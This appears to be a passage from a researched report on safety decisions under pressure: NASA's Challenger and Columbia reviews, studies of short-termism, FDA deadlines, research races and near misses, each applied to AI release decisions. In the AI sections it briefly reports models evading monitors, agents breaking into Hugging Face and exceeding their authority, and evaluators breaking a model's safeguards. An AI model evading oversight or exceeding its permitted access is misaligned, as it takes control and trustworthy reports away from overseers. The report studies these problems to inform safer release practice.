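The philosopher Robert Allinson rejected this reading in *The "Cog in the Machine" Manifesto* (1998). He argued that the launch was an irresponsible choice, and that calling it a mistake concealed who was to blame. NASA's leaders had deliberately weakened the agency's safety system, and they had chosen Thiokol's booster although its engineering design ranked lowest of the four. The evening before the launch, managers heard directly from the two engineers who knew most about the O-rings, and launched anyway.

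He also denied that past erosion could show a margin of safety, and cited the physicist Richard Feynman, a member of the commission. Feynman argued that if a beam in a new bridge cracks a third of the way through under its expected load, the design has failed, because the beam was not supposed to crack. The partial crack doesn't show that the bridge has a safety factor of three.

Allinson's case is strongest for that last evening, when the managers had an explicit warning. Breaking no rule does not excuse them, since a decision can follow every rule and still be reckless. But his account explains less well why so many engineers and managers approved one flight after another in the years before. Vaughan also blamed senior leaders for decisions that had compromised safety, so the two disagree more about how much blame the managers deserve than about what happened.

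The space shuttle Columbia broke up on its return to Earth on 1 February 2003, killing its crew of seven, after a piece of insulating foam had struck its wing during launch. The original design requirements did not allow for such strikes, but foam had come off the same part of the fuel tank on about 10% of the flights with usable images. In October 2002, a large piece hit one of the boosters during another launch. NASA classified the problem as less serious than it had classified earlier cases, and postponed the deadline for a fix until after Columbia's flight. It was also trying to meet a deadline for the International Space Station, and delays from other problems had used up the slack in its schedule.

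While Columbia was in orbit, engineers tried to estimate the damage with a tool, but the debris was 400 times larger than the standard in the tool's database. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board published a transcript of a meeting whose chair, Linda Ham, asked whether they hadn't seen pieces this size before. She then described the strike as something to repair after landing, as on other flights. Nobody at the meeting asked a technical question about the engineers' analysis.

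The Board concluded that NASA had treated foam strikes much as it had treated O-ring erosion, examining the incidents "separately, one at a time". Vaughan largely wrote the chapter that compares the accidents, according to *Critical Issues in the History of Spaceflight* (2006), a NASA history, so the Board's conclusion is not independent support for her theory. The transcript and the flight records are better support because they predate the accident.

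Safe returns had made both faults look less dangerous than they were. NASA's management put the risk of losing a shuttle at 1 in 100,000 flights, whereas Feynman used past performance to estimate it at about 1 in 100. Even if Feynman was right, NASA had a 79% chance of safely completing the 24 flights before the Challenger accident, and a 42% chance of safely completing the 87 between the two accidents. The safe flights therefore gave managers little reason to prefer their own figure to his.

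Despite schedule pressure, NASA stopped launches, sometimes for months, over faults that could clearly destroy a shuttle, such as damaged wiring. The pressure did more harm when managers had already classified a problem as routine, because NASA would not delay launches for one.

The Board also criticised NASA's pre-launch reviews. It thought that requiring everyone responsible to sign left nobody accountable. Engineers' doubts got lost as each level of management summarised the analysis for the next. The Board recommended that an independent technical authority decide which departures from the standards to allow and what counted as an anomaly. This authority would have its own funding and no responsibility for the schedule.

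### What AI companies could copy

AI developers mostly lack a total like the one the NRC uses. Analysts can calculate a reactor's core damage frequency because the plant changes slowly, its pumps and valves have long records, and they can list most of the ways an accident could damage the core. An AI model may have abilities that its developer has not discovered, attackers keep finding new ways to misuse it, and a successor may replace it within months. METR could not get a reliable figure even for one ability of GPT-5.6 Sol. Estimating the chance that a model will cause a catastrophe would be harder still, and the result, like NASA's figure of 1 in 100,000, could be stated confidently with little data behind it.

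For failures that happen often enough to count, AI companies could still limit the total. Suppose a company's AI agents perform 40 million tasks a month and seriously exceed their authority 3 times per million tasks, or 120 times a month. The company launches a better model that does so only once per million tasks but performs 100 million tasks a month. If use of the old model stays the same, the total rises from 120 to 220 a month. Comparing only the two rates would make the new model look three times as safe. Under a limit of 150 a month, the company would have to retire the old model or restrict access to one of them.

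Such a limit would make reviewers consider heavy use and older models, which they can easily miss when they compare two system cards. It would not measure the risk of a catastrophe, since a thousand small breaches may do less harm than one large one.

An AI company can keep a record of earlier decisions without estimating probabilities. OpenAI released Astra knowing that it could sometimes evade monitors when testers told it to. If its successor evaded them slightly more often, reviewers who compared it only with Astra might see nothing new, just as NASA's engineers saw nothing new in each slightly worse case of erosion. The company could record why it accepted the weakness in Astra and what level of evasion would stop a later release. It would have to set that level before it saw the next model's results, or it could raise the level to fit them.

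AI companies have sometimes acted on warning signs rather than treating them as normal. OpenAI stopped some of its training and tightened its controls after its agents broke into Hugging Face. The milder incidents that Amodei said had already happened across the industry are more like the early O-ring erosion, because nothing terrible followed from them and developers could get used to them.

The history of the 510(k) process is most relevant to the "safe reference model" rule in the EU's Code of Practice. A reference model normally needs a full risk assessment, which many 510(k) predicates never had. But models from before the Code can also qualify, much as the FDA accepts devices from before 1976 as predicates. A long chain of comparisons could then start from a model that nobody assessed by the Code's standards.

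The 737 MAX is a reason to test the whole product when a company gives an approved model new tools or more freedom to act. OpenAI's separate tests of its dots agents, which run on the already approved Astra, are a good example.

The NRC's method also depends on a regulator that earns nothing from the change. The plant's owner calculates the risk, but the NRC reaches its own judgement. An AI company that adopted the same kind of limit by itself would calculate the total risk, set the limit and decide whether it had stayed within it.

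Developers of hosted models can withdraw a faulty model in a day, whereas a patient with a faulty hip implant needs another operation. But developers have to know about the fault first. The ASR's problems took nine months to show up in a registry that systematically followed patients, and in nine months the lead on Epoch AI's index would typically change about five times. If a fault in an AI model took that long to appear, the developer might already have built several successors with the same flaw.

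## Do companies give up long-term value for short-term results?

Some do, although most of the measured effects are small. The accidents at Boeing and NASA cannot show how common the problem is, because investigators rarely study projects that went well under the same pressure. Economists have looked for broader evidence in surveys, company accounts, executives' pay and injury records. They found that managers under pressure to report good profits often cut spending that would pay off later, and that injuries are more common at companies that only just meet profit forecasts. Economists still disagree about whether this does much damage to companies or the economy.

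*Short-termism* means choosing a smaller early gain over a larger later one because of incentives or pressure, not because the early gain is worth more, as it often is. Suppose a company could spend $100 million now to receive $300 million in ten years. If its investors could earn 12% a year elsewhere at the same risk, the $300 million would be worth $97 million today, and the company should refuse. If they could earn 8%, it would be worth $139 million, and refusing would be a mistake.

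Outsiders may see that a company refused an investment, but they rarely know what it expected to earn or which discount rate was right. A company may cut research because its chief executive wants a better quarter, because it has run out of good ideas, or because it used to waste money on bad ones, and its accounts look much the same in each case. Comparing companies by how they pay their executives doesn't reveal the reason either. A board that expects few good projects may choose short-term rewards, so low investment and short-term pay can go together even if neither causes the other.

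### Why managers cut what investors cannot see

Jeremy Stein's *Efficient Capital Markets, Inefficient Firms* (1989) showed that even in a well-informed stock market, managers who care about the share price can have a reason to cut useful spending if investors cannot see the cut. Some economists had doubted this, reasoning that the share price should fall when investors notice such a cut, so these managers would have no reason to make it.

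In Stein's model, part of a company's profit is lasting and part is temporary, but investors see only the total, which they use to forecast later profits. A manager can raise this year's profit by skipping an investment that looks like an ordinary cost in the accounts, such as extra staff to look after customers. The company then loses more next year than it gained this year, even after allowing for interest.

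Let *r* be the yearly return that investors require, and *π* the fraction of the manager's shares that he or she will soon sell. Let *α* be the amount by which an extra $1 of profit this year raises investors' forecast for every later year. The manager makes an unseen investment of $1 only if it brings in at least this much next year:

(1 + *r*)/(1 − *π*) × (1 + *πα*/*r*)

If the manager plans to sell nothing, this equals 1 + *r*, which is the right standard for shareholders. If *r* is 10% and *α* is 20 cents, an extra $1 of profit today adds $2 to the share value, because 20 cents a year forever is worth $2 at 10%. If the manager will also sell 5% of his or her shares, the formula gives about $1.27. The manager therefore rejects unseen investments that return less than 27%, although shareholders would benefit from any that return more than 10%.

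Investors in the model expect managers to inflate profits and allow for it when they value the shares. But if one manager stopped, investors would still make the same allowance and conclude that the company was doing badly. Everyone would be better off if all managers were honest and investors believed them, but each manager would then have a reason to cheat.

The problem is smaller when current profit is a poor predictor of future profit. If *α* were zero, the required return in the example would fall from 27% to about 16%. Stein used this to explain why investors may pay high prices for a young biotechnology company that is losing money, while managers of a mature company worry about every quarter's results.

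Stein's argument also explains why short-termism is hard to measure. Managers have the most reason to cut the investments that are least visible in company accounts, so a study of factories and equipment could miss much of the problem.

### What executives admit

For *The economic implications of corporate financial reporting* (2005), Graham, Harvey and Rajgopal collected usable surveys from about 400 companies, mostly from chief financial officers, and interviewed 20 executives at length. About 80% of those surveyed said their company might cut spending on items such as research, advertising and maintenance to reach a profit target. About 55% said it might delay a new project even if this meant a small loss of value.

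The executives in the survey also estimated how likely their company would be to go ahead with a project that would return 16% a year. In the scenario, the company's funding cost 12% a year and stock market analysts had forecast a profit of $1.90 a share.

| Profit per share without the project | Profit per share with it | Average chance of going ahead |
|---|---|---|
| $2.00 | $1.90 | 80% |
| $1.90 | $1.80 | 59% |
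| $1.80 | $1.70 | 55% |
| $1.40 | $1.30 | 52% |

The project is equally good in every row, yet executives are 21 percentage points less likely to go ahead with it when it would cause the company to miss the forecast. In the last row, the company is already 50 cents short and has little left to protect, so Graham and colleagues had expected more executives to go ahead than did. Executives may therefore want to avoid reporting lower profits as well as missing the forecast.

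Most of the executives did not think they were behaving badly. They expected investors to treat a narrowly missed target as a sign of hidden problems, and more than three-quarters agreed that managers want to meet targets partly to protect their reputations. Bonuses seemed to matter much less.

The survey's best-known finding is that 78% of executives would sacrifice value to make profits smoother from year to year. Later articles have often misreported this as the share who would do so to meet a target.

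Only about one in ten of the executives approached took part, and people don't always do what they say they would. Executives at private companies gave much the same answers as those at listed ones. Of those at the few dozen private companies in the sample, 59% said they might delay a project. So pressure to show good results evidently doesn't come only from the stock market.

### Do listed companies invest less?

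In *Corporate Investment and Stock Market Listing* (2014), Asker, Farre-Mensa and Ljungqvist used private companies to estimate how listed ones would invest without pressure from the stock market. They matched 2,595 listed US companies with 1,476 private ones of similar size in the same industries, using data from 2001 to 2011. The private companies increased their buildings, equipment and other fixed assets by an average of 6.8% of total assets a year, compared with 3.7% for the listed ones. Investment at the private companies also responded about four times as strongly to sales growth as investment at the listed ones.

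Asker and colleagues found no difference in responsiveness between private and public companies in industries where share prices hardly react to news about profits. The difference grew as share prices became more sensitive to that news, as a theory of short-termism predicts. Private owners wasting money on expansion could explain the gap on its own, but would be a weaker explanation for this pattern.

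Typical private and listed companies, though, differed much less than the averages suggest, because most companies invest little in most years. The largest tenth of listed companies responded more strongly to new opportunities than the private companies did. The data on private companies also left out research spending, which matters a great deal in technology. Asker and colleagues cite Bernstein's evidence that companies produce as many patents after going public as before, but that those patents are less novel.

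### When executives can sell their shares

Chief executives often receive part of their pay in shares that they cannot sell until a set date, when the shares *vest*. Boards usually fix these dates years in advance, so the dates are unlikely to depend on how many good projects a company has in a particular quarter. *Equity Vesting and Investment* (Edmans, Fang and Lewellen, 2016) uses these dates to test whether executives behave differently when they are about to sell.

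Investment grew more slowly in quarters when more of the chief executive's shares vested. When the value of the vesting shares was one standard deviation higher, a fairly typical variation, growth in research and capital spending was lower by 0.2% of the company's assets a year, or about 11% of the average investment rate. Companies were also more likely to issue optimistic profit forecasts in the same quarter, and chief executives tended to sell shares soon afterwards.

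These executives may have cut only wasteful projects. Edmans and colleagues found no improvement in other measures of efficiency, such as operating costs relative to sales, which counts against that explanation but does not rule it out. They knew how much companies invested but not whether the cut projects were worthwhile.

Edmans, Fang and Huang (2019), in *The Long-Term Consequences of Short-Term Incentives*, avoided this problem by studying share buybacks and takeovers, whose later results are easier to observe. In data from 2006 to 2015, both were slightly more common when more of a chief executive's shares vested. For takeovers, a one-standard-deviation rise in vesting shares was associated with annualised stock returns that were 1.47 percentage points higher in the two quarters around the announcement. Returns were then 0.37 to 0.79 points lower in each of the next four years, although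 the second year's difference could have been due to chance.

This is some of the best evidence that executives give up later value for an early rise in the share price. But the studies cover takeovers, which are public, so they do not show what executives do with spending that nobody outside the company can see.

Research spending is a closer comparison, because it lowers profit now and pays off later, if at all. *The Macro Impact of Short-Termism* (Terry, 2023) reported that companies that barely met analysts' forecasts had slower growth in research spending and later innovated less. Managers who narrowly missed the forecasts received lower pay.

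Terry then built a model of the whole economy to estimate the effects of short-termism. In the model, profit targets raise the value of companies by about 1%, because they stop managers from spending shareholders' money on projects that mainly benefit the managers. But the targets also reduce research that would have helped other companies and their customers. Marginal Revolution's *The costs of short-termism?* (2023) quotes his estimates that short-termism slows economic growth by 0.05 percentage points a year and lowers social welfare by about 1%. His 2017 draft put the loss of growth at 0.1 points, so the size of the effect depends considerably on how he modelled it.

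If Terry is right, a board acting in its shareholders' interest may want to keep the pressure for short-term results, even though society would be better off with less of it.

### Earnings pressure and workplace injuries

Workplace safety is a closer parallel to release decisions, because careful work costs money now and the accidents it guards against might never happen. Caskey and Ozel (2017), in *Earnings expectations and employee safety*, compared injury rates at companies that met or just beat analysts' forecasts with rates at companies that missed them or beat them comfortably. Their sample covered 868 companies and 35,350 yearly records from individual workplaces, according to their account reposted in MEC&F Expert Engineers' *Workplace Injuries Are More Common When Companies Face Earnings Pressure* (2017).

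About one worker in 24 was injured at the companies that met or just beat the forecasts, compared with one in 27 at the others, OHS Insider reported. That is about five more injured workers per thousand. After Caskey and Ozel allowed for other differences, injury rates were still 5% to 15% higher in periods when a company met or just beat its forecast. In those periods, employees had heavier workloads and companies had cut more of the spending that managers can easily postpone.

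These results are consistent with managers rushing production and skimping on safety to gain the last few cents of profit they need to reach a target. But high demand could also have raised both profits and injuries by keeping the companies busy, even if managers weren't trying to reach a target. The cuts in spending are harder to explain by high demand.

Companies also have more workplace injuries when they are short of money. Cohn and Wardlaw (2016), in *Financing Constraints and Workplace Safety*, found that injury rates rose with a company's debt and when its cash flow fell unexpectedly, and dropped when cash flow rose. They also found that companies with more injuries were worth substantially less, so saving money on safety may often have hurt shareholders too. When a company breaks the terms of a loan, its lenders gain power to demand savings, and *Creditor Control Rights and Workplace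 Safety* (2023) reports that workplace safety then gets worse.

*Demand Conditions and Worker Safety* (Charles, Johnson and colleagues, 2022) found that injuries and breaches of safety rules at US metal mines rose substantially when world metal prices rose, even though the mines had more money to spend on safety. Higher prices also made every hour of lost production more expensive. When a mine received more cash without any increase in the value of its output, injuries fell.

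Attention from the stock market can even help. Bradley, Mao and Zhang, in *Does Analyst Coverage Affect Workplace Safety?*, found fewer injuries at companies followed by more analysts. Those companies also invested more in safety and were more likely to link the chief executive's pay to it. Managers may therefore be tempted to cut corners to meet analysts' forecasts, but they also find it harder to ignore the results when analysts ask about them.

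### Why prevention loses to urgent work

Safety work can also be neglected in organisations without shareholders. Nelson Repenning and John Sterman, who study management at MIT, described how this happens in their 2001 article "Nobody Ever Gets Credit for Fixing Problems that Never Happened". When a team falls behind, its manager can ask people to work harder on the task at hand or give them time to improve their tools and methods. Working harder brings results at once, whereas improvement takes time away from the task, so results get worse before they get better.

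A manager can get an even quicker gain by cancelling maintenance or training, because a team's equipment and skills deteriorate gradually. Suppose eight members of a ten-person team test new models while two maintain the team's tools. Before a launch, the manager moves those two to testing as well, and output rises by 25%. Without maintenance, everyone's productivity then falls by 3% a week. After eight weeks, the ten people complete slightly less work a week than the eight did before.

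For the first seven weeks, however, the decision looks right. If the launch is in week four, the manager gets credit for meeting the date, and the neglected tools may hurt a different launch. Repenning and Sterman argued that managers also draw the wrong lesson. Managers see output rise under pressure and later fall, and conclude that people have started slacking off and need more pressure. The team then has even less time for maintenance. Repenning and Sterman called this cycle a capability trap.

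According to this account, a company can fall into the trap simply because the effects of neglect are delayed, even if it isn't greedy or publicly traded. The account is based on case studies and simulations, so it is better evidence of how the trap works than of how common it is.

### The sceptics' case

Steven Kaplan, an economist at the University of Chicago, wrote in "Are U.S. Companies Too Short-Term Oriented?" (2018) that critics of short-termism had been predicting decline since about 1980. If companies had neglected the future for that long, he argued, their profits should have suffered by then, but US corporate profits were near record highs. Venture capital funds should also have earned unusually high returns from the good long-term projects that listed companies had passed up, but they had not done so consistently.

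Mark Roe, a law professor at Harvard, made a related argument in *Missing the Target* (2022). Corporate research spending in the United States had grown, and investment had been no stronger in rich countries that rely less on stock markets. Some of the most valuable listed companies were technology firms that spent heavily on long-term goals.

Markets can reward long-term investment even if most shareholders plan to sell soon. *Shareholder Trading Practices and Corporate Investment Horizons* explains that a trader can profit from a plan to modernise a factory before the work pays off, because the share price rises as soon as other investors learn of the plan and expect it to succeed. The argument is weaker when prices also move for reasons unrelated to a company's prospects, since these swings could make it more expensive to raise money for long projects.

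Share prices tend to rise when companies announce new investments, but Stein showed that this would happen even if managers were underinvesting. If managers accept only projects that return at least 27% and reject many that return 15%, each project they announce is exceptionally good, and investors should welcome it. The price rises therefore do not support the economist Michael Jensen's inference that managers had no reason to underinvest.

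*Innovation under Pressure*, by Almeida, Fos, Hsu and colleagues, most directly challenges the research on profit targets. It studies companies that had a strong incentive to buy back their own shares to raise profit per share and reach a target. Other inventors cited these companies' later patents more often, and the patents were more valuable. The gains came mainly from companies that were already good at innovation and that reorganised their research without cutting it. Pressure can evidently make some companies choose their projects better, although Terry found less innovation at companies that just met forecasts.

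Kaplan and Roe give good reasons to reject the claim that short-termism is ruining the economy. But their evidence cannot rule out an effect of the size Terry estimated, because the difference between 2% and 1.95% annual growth would not be noticeable in national figures. Record profits are also a poor test of safety, because a company may be more profitable when it exposes other people to danger.

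Their point about distant profits holds for investments that investors can see and believe in, such as a factory or a promising drug. It applies much less to prevention, because investors can rarely observe it and it produces nothing to sell even when it works.

### What carries over to AI developers

At first sight, the example of AI developers supports those who doubt that companies give up long-term value for short-term results. Anthropic raised $81 billion in the largest initial public offering on record, WPXI reported, although it had made an operating loss in its latest reported quarter. Its investors are willing to wait for profits.

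Investors may be less patient about slow growth than about low profit. Aghion and Stein (2008) studied how companies choose between growing faster and earning more on each sale, and how that choice interacts with what investors emphasise at the time. For an AI company, the short-term result to protect may therefore be revenue growth or a lead over rivals. In Stein's terms, investors may learn little about Anthropic's future from its current profit, but a quarter of slow growth could change their forecasts a great deal. They would soon see the effect of a late model on revenue growth, whereas they cannot easily see an extra month of safety tests.

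Terry's finding about research spending probably does not apply directly to Anthropic, which has strong reasons to keep that spending high. A change in what it researches is easier to hide than a cut in spending. If Anthropic reduced safety work from about 6% of its research computing, the share it reported for a week in July, to 3% and used the difference to improve its models, its accounts would show the same total research spending.

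The comparison of listed and private companies is even less useful here. Its main result does not hold for the very largest listed companies, and most of its firms were tiny compared with Anthropic. Asker and colleagues also found that companies invested less after going public, but they only studied companies that raised no new money when they listed.

That new money makes the injury studies harder to apply. If AI companies behave like the firms Cohn and Wardlaw studied, $81 billion should make it easier to pay for safety, but it covers only about 9% of the spending Anthropic had already committed to. The mines are a closer match, because demand for AI is booming and each week without a new model is expensive. The mines' record suggests that a rich company in a boom may still neglect safety to produce more.

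Caskey and Ozel's results could become relevant once analysts publish regular forecasts for Anthropic. The company will finish its first quarter as a listed firm in December 2026, so there is no record to examine yet. The vesting studies suggest another test. If executives can sell many shares on known dates, outsiders could check whether Anthropic launches more models, or shortens its tests, just before those dates. Anthropic's share classes may protect its executives from some shareholder pressure, but executives who own shares can still gain from a higher price.

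Private developers face this problem too. In Stein's model, a company that will soon need to sell new shares has the same reason to inflate its results as a manager who is about to sell existing shares. An AI company that raises money every few months may therefore face more pressure than a listed company with plenty of cash. Going public could have reduced this pressure on Anthropic while adding the pressure of quarterly reports.

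A hasty release may be the best choice for a company even over ten years, if customers who leave during a delay never come back. A perfectly patient company may still launch too early for everyone else's good, because it would not bear most of the harm from a disaster.

The earlier example of a delayed launch shows how the two problems combine. Two more weeks of review would reduce the firm's expected loss from a failure by $20 million. If delay cost $8 million a week, those two weeks would cost $16 million, so the firm would gain by waiting. But if its executives expected to sell their shares before any failure, and so counted only half of the expected loss, they would value the extra review at only $10 million and launch at once.

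## Do deadlines and rivalry make safety decisions worse?

Deadlines and rivalry often seem to make safety decisions worse. Drugs that the FDA approved just before a deadline went on to have more safety problems than drugs it approved at other times, and scientists racing to publish did less careful work. But competition can also improve safety, as it seems to have done among English hospitals.

These studies come closer to examining a release sign-off than the research on earnings pressure does, because they track how individual approvals or pieces of work turned out. None covers an AI developer, and most compare cases that may have differed from the start, since researchers can rarely assign deadlines or rivals at random.

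### Drugs approved just before a deadline

For two decades before 1992, the FDA had no time limit for reviewing a new drug. Congress then let it charge drug companies fees to pay for more reviewers, and in return the FDA had to finish 90% of reviews on time. It had six months for "priority" drugs, which promise a significant improvement on existing treatments, and 12 months for the rest, later shortened to 10. If it missed these targets, it could lose tens of millions of dollars in fees.

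*Drug Review Deadlines and Subsequent Safety Problems* (Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn, 2008) linked drug approvals in the last two months before a deadline to more safety problems. Clark Nardinelli and two FDA colleagues disputed this in the same journal, and Carpenter's team corrected its figures. A 2012 follow-up covered a longer period and is the better guide.

In their follow-up, *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion*, Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues (2012) first checked whether the deadlines had changed the timing of decisions. Under the six-month limit, a priority drug still under review was about eight times as likely to be approved in the sixth month as in the fourth. By the eighth month the rate had fallen nearly twelvefold. There was no such peak before the law, and when the limit for other drugs fell from 12 months to 10, approvals in the tenth month jumped.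 The deadlines almost certainly caused approvals to cluster near the limits.

The evidence on safety is less certain. It comes from 337 drugs the FDA approved between 1993 and 2007, though the data on safety alerts cover only 247 of them. The table compares drugs approved in the last two months before a deadline with all the others. The ranges are calculated from the study's standard errors.

| What happened later | Last two months, compared with other times | Approximate 95% range |
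|---|---|---|
| New "black-box" warning about a serious risk | Odds 3.3 times as high | 1.2 to 8.7 |
| Withdrawal for safety reasons | Odds 6.9 times as high | 1.5 to 32 |
| Safety alerts | 1.7 times as many | 1.1 to 2.6 |
| A dosage form discontinued | Odds 1.5 times as high | 0.8 to 2.9 |

Withdrawals are rare, so the second range is very wide. It supports the claim that last-minute approvals led to more withdrawals, but gives little indication of how many more. The last result could easily be due to chance.

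Difficult drugs might explain the pattern even if reviewers did not rush. Reviewers may approve a drug at the last minute because they have doubts about it, and such a drug may be more dangerous however long they take. Carpenter and colleagues adjusted for the disease, the drug's priority status, the number of existing treatments and the company's experience, but they could not measure reviewers' doubts. However, their comparison group included drugs that missed the deadline, which were presumably even harder to judge. If difficulty alone explained the pattern, including those drugs should have narrowed the gap between the two groups.

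Rushing could also do harm when approval is the right decision. Near the end of a review, reviewers settle the drug's label, including its warnings and who should not take it. In a 2003 survey by government inspectors, FDA staff worried about a rush to finish labels. An AI company may likewise still be working on a model's filters just before launch, as OpenAI was with GPT-5.5 after UK AISI broke its safeguards.

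Later findings are mixed. *Significant Safety Events Found in a Third of FDA-Approved Drugs, Study Finds* (Brennan, 2017) describes a study of 222 drugs that the FDA approved from 2001 to 2010, which also found more safety events after near-deadline approvals. Only three of the study's 123 events were withdrawals, and the rest were warnings and other safety announcements. But *Evaluation of Pre-marketing Factors to Predict Post-marketing Boxed Warnings and Safety Withdrawals* (Schick, Miller and colleagues, 2017) found that few easily quantified facts from a review predicted serious problems later, with the exceptions of priority status and an existing boxed warning. The team, which included two of the three FDA officials who had disputed the 2008 study, concluded that reviewers might be unable to avoid these problems with the data they currently get.

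If that is right, giving reviewers another month with the same file would often achieve little, and they would need new trials instead. AI evaluators have had a similar problem when their tests could no longer measure a new model. But a hurried reviewer may also miss things that are hard to quantify, such as an odd pattern in a few patients' records, and Schick and colleagues' conclusion does not rule this out.

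### Approvals before the holidays

Drug regulators also seem to hurry when no rule requires it. In *Internal Deadlines, Drug Approvals, and Safety Problems*, Cohen, Gurun and Li (2020) examined 3,312 drug approvals in the United States and 4,871 in Europe and Asia. They found that 15% of the American approvals and 21% of the others came in December, whereas an even spread would put about 8% in each month.

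Reviewers apparently approved more at the end of the year because they wanted to finish pending work. Formal targets do not explain the rise, since Cohen and colleagues knew of no country that judged its regulator on year-end output, and the FDA's reporting year ends in September. Approvals also bunched at the end of each month. They rose in the United States in the week before Thanksgiving and in Asia in the week before Lunar New Year, but neither holiday had that effect elsewhere.

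The drugs approved in December had about 20% more reports of side effects than comparable drugs approved in other months. The excess was larger in years when December had a larger share of approvals, with about 10% more reports per December drug for a rise of 9 percentage points in that share. This suggests that a heavy workload made the problem worse.

Cohen and colleagues tested two other explanations for the result. Regulators don't seem to have saved their hardest cases for the end of the year, since the December drugs were no more novel than others and the result held after allowing for disease and priority status. Companies also don't seem to have timed their applications to get a lenient December review, since US drugs due for a decision in December had no more reports of side effects than the rest.

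That last result is also some evidence against the rushing explanation. If hurried December reviews caused the harm, drugs due for a decision in December should show at least some of it. They don't, possibly because the FDA decides many cases earlier or later than their due date, which would make this a weak test. But some unmeasured difference between the drugs could also be responsible.

Counting reports can mislead, because people file more reports about a popular drug than about a dangerous drug that few people take. Adjusting for market size in the United States did not change the result. The estimate that rushed reviews cause at least 1,400 deaths a year in the United States and the European Union is harder to trust, because it assumes that the drug caused the death in every reported case and that an unhurried review would have prevented the whole December excess.

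Cohen and colleagues could not measure how many patients benefited from getting a drug sooner. They acknowledged that if regulators are generally too cautious, a quicker review might do more good than harm. But there is no obvious reason why the best standard of review would be looser in December than in November.

### Scientists racing to publish

Deadlines come from a rule or a calendar, but a rival can finish at any moment. In *Race to the Bottom*, Hill and Stein (2025) studied this competitive pressure among structural biologists, who work out the three-dimensional shapes of proteins and get much of their credit for publishing a structure first.

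In their model, scientists decide how long to work on a project without knowing how far their rivals have got. More time improves the result but raises the risk that somebody else publishes first. Important projects attract more scientists, so each has more reason to hurry. The model therefore predicts that the most important work will be the most rushed and the least well done.

Hill and Stein tested this using the Protein Data Bank, a public archive that scores each structure on objective measures, such as the level of detail the experimental data can resolve. They estimated a project's importance by predicting its later citations from facts scientists would have known at the start, such as how many papers already mentioned the protein.

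Scientists finished the more important projects (the 90th percentile on this scale) over two months sooner than the less important ones (the 10th percentile), and the quality was about 0.7 standard deviations lower. If quality scores follow a bell curve, a drop of that size moves a structure from the middle of the ranking to roughly the bottom quarter.

The difficulty of working with important proteins doesn't seem to fully explain why their structures were of lower quality. Controlling for complexity made little difference. Hill and Stein also looked at some publicly funded teams that aim to map a wide variety of proteins and care less about publishing first. Only about 20% of these teams' structures ever appear in a journal, compared with more than 80% of the others. Important proteins should be equally hard for both groups, but quality fell more steeply with importance among the scientists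 competing for credit.

Hill and Stein also ran a survey experiment that randomly varied how much competition researchers from several fields were told to expect. Those told to expect strong competition planned to work faster and do fewer quality checks. People may not do what they say in a survey, but random assignment rules out harder projects as the explanation.

Later teams eventually made up most of the lost quality, usually by running a whole new experiment. These repairs have cost about $120,000 each, or between $2.3 billion and $6.6 billion in total since 1971, so careful work the first time would have been cheaper. An AI developer can also repair a hosted model after launch, often more cheaply. But attackers can use a poorly protected model until it is repaired, while a poor protein structure mostly wastes other scientists' time.

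The prediction about important projects is worrying for AI because a company's flagship model is both the most likely to need a careful review and the one the company most wants to launch before a rival does.

### When customers want a lenient inspector

Competition can also make inspectors more lenient when their customers want to pass. In many places, private garages test whether cars meet pollution limits, and drivers choose which garage to use. Bennett, Pierce and colleagues (2013) analysed 28 million such tests from more than 11,000 garages in *Customer-Driven Misconduct*. Garages with more competitors passed cars at higher rates. They were also more likely to lose the customers they failed, which gave them a reason to be lenient.

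The link between competition and higher pass rates is plausible but not certain, because the garages were not placed at random. Cars near a cluster of garages may be cleaner than cars elsewhere, which would also raise the pass rate. But cleaner cars would not explain why drivers who failed were more likely to leave when they had more garages to choose from.

Hospitals in England are an example of competition improving safety. In 2006 the National Health Service began to let patients choose where to have planned treatment, while the government kept prices fixed so that hospitals had to compete on quality. In "Death by Market Power" (2013), Martin Gaynor, Rodrigo Moreno-Serra and Carol Propper compared hospitals with many nearby rivals to those with few, before and after the change. They reported that death rates fell more where hospitals faced more competition, without higher spending.

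The main weakness is that hospitals with many rivals are mostly in cities, where other things may have changed at the same time. One measure was deaths after heart attacks, although patients who arrive by ambulance rarely choose their hospital. The economists treated those deaths as a sign of how well the whole hospital was run, which is reasonable but indirect.

In both cases competition gave customers more of what they wanted, so it improved safety only where the customers were the ones in danger. Patients want to survive, but drivers want their cars to pass the emissions test, and other people breathe the exhaust. Limits on price competition do not explain the difference between hospitals and garages, since the garages also had little freedom to compete on price.

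AI customers likewise have more reason to pay for reliable agents than for filters that protect strangers. The garages are a closer match for outside evaluators who depend on developers for access. Lawrence Chan has remarked that evaluators have to stay on a company's good side, which is much the same pressure. The pressure may be weaker for AI evaluators, because some are nonprofits or government bodies and all need a reputation for honesty. But a developer that dislikes one evaluator's findings can still invite a different evaluator next time.

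### How a lucky escape changes judgement

Reviewers can also become less careful when nothing has gone wrong. In "How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk" (2008), Robin Dillon and Catherine Tinsley of Georgetown University tested how people respond to near misses, in which only luck prevents a disaster.

In one experiment, people read about the manager of an uncrewed space mission that succeeded, failed or escaped failure by luck. The manager made the same decisions in each version. Participants rated the lucky manager about as highly as the successful one, and well above the one whose mission failed.

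In another experiment, participants directing a simulated Mars rover had to decide whether to drive on when a severe storm was likely. Those who knew the rover had come through earlier storms unharmed were more willing to drive. Everyone had the same information about how likely a storm was to wreck the rover, so the earlier escapes were poor evidence that the next drive would be safe.

Participants in such experiments aren't risking a real spacecraft, and a professional reviewer might be more careful. But NASA's engineers reasoned in a similar way about O-ring erosion before the Challenger disaster, when lives were at stake.

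A near miss can make people more or less cautious, depending on how it is described. In experiments about hurricanes that Tinsley, Dillon and Matthew Cronin published in 2012, people took more precautions when the description of an earlier near miss stressed how close the damage had come, and fewer when it suggested that the danger had passed them by.

An example with invented numbers shows how much the interpretation of a near miss could matter to an AI reviewer. The reviewer thinks the risk of severe failure from each of the company's releases is equally likely to be 0.5% or 5%, which averages 2.75%. After one launch, an attacker gets past the filters and fails only because some equipment breaks. Suppose such near misses follow 20% of releases if the true risk is 5%, but only 2% if it is 0.5%.

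| What the reviewer concludes | New estimate of the risk per release |
|---|---|
| "The launch caused no disaster" | 2.7% |
| "Only luck prevented a disaster" | 4.6% |

The reviewer who counts the launch as a success becomes slightly more confident, although the same event should have raised the estimated risk of disaster by about two-thirds. Even ten launches in a row without a disaster, with no other information, would lower that estimate only to about 2.2%.

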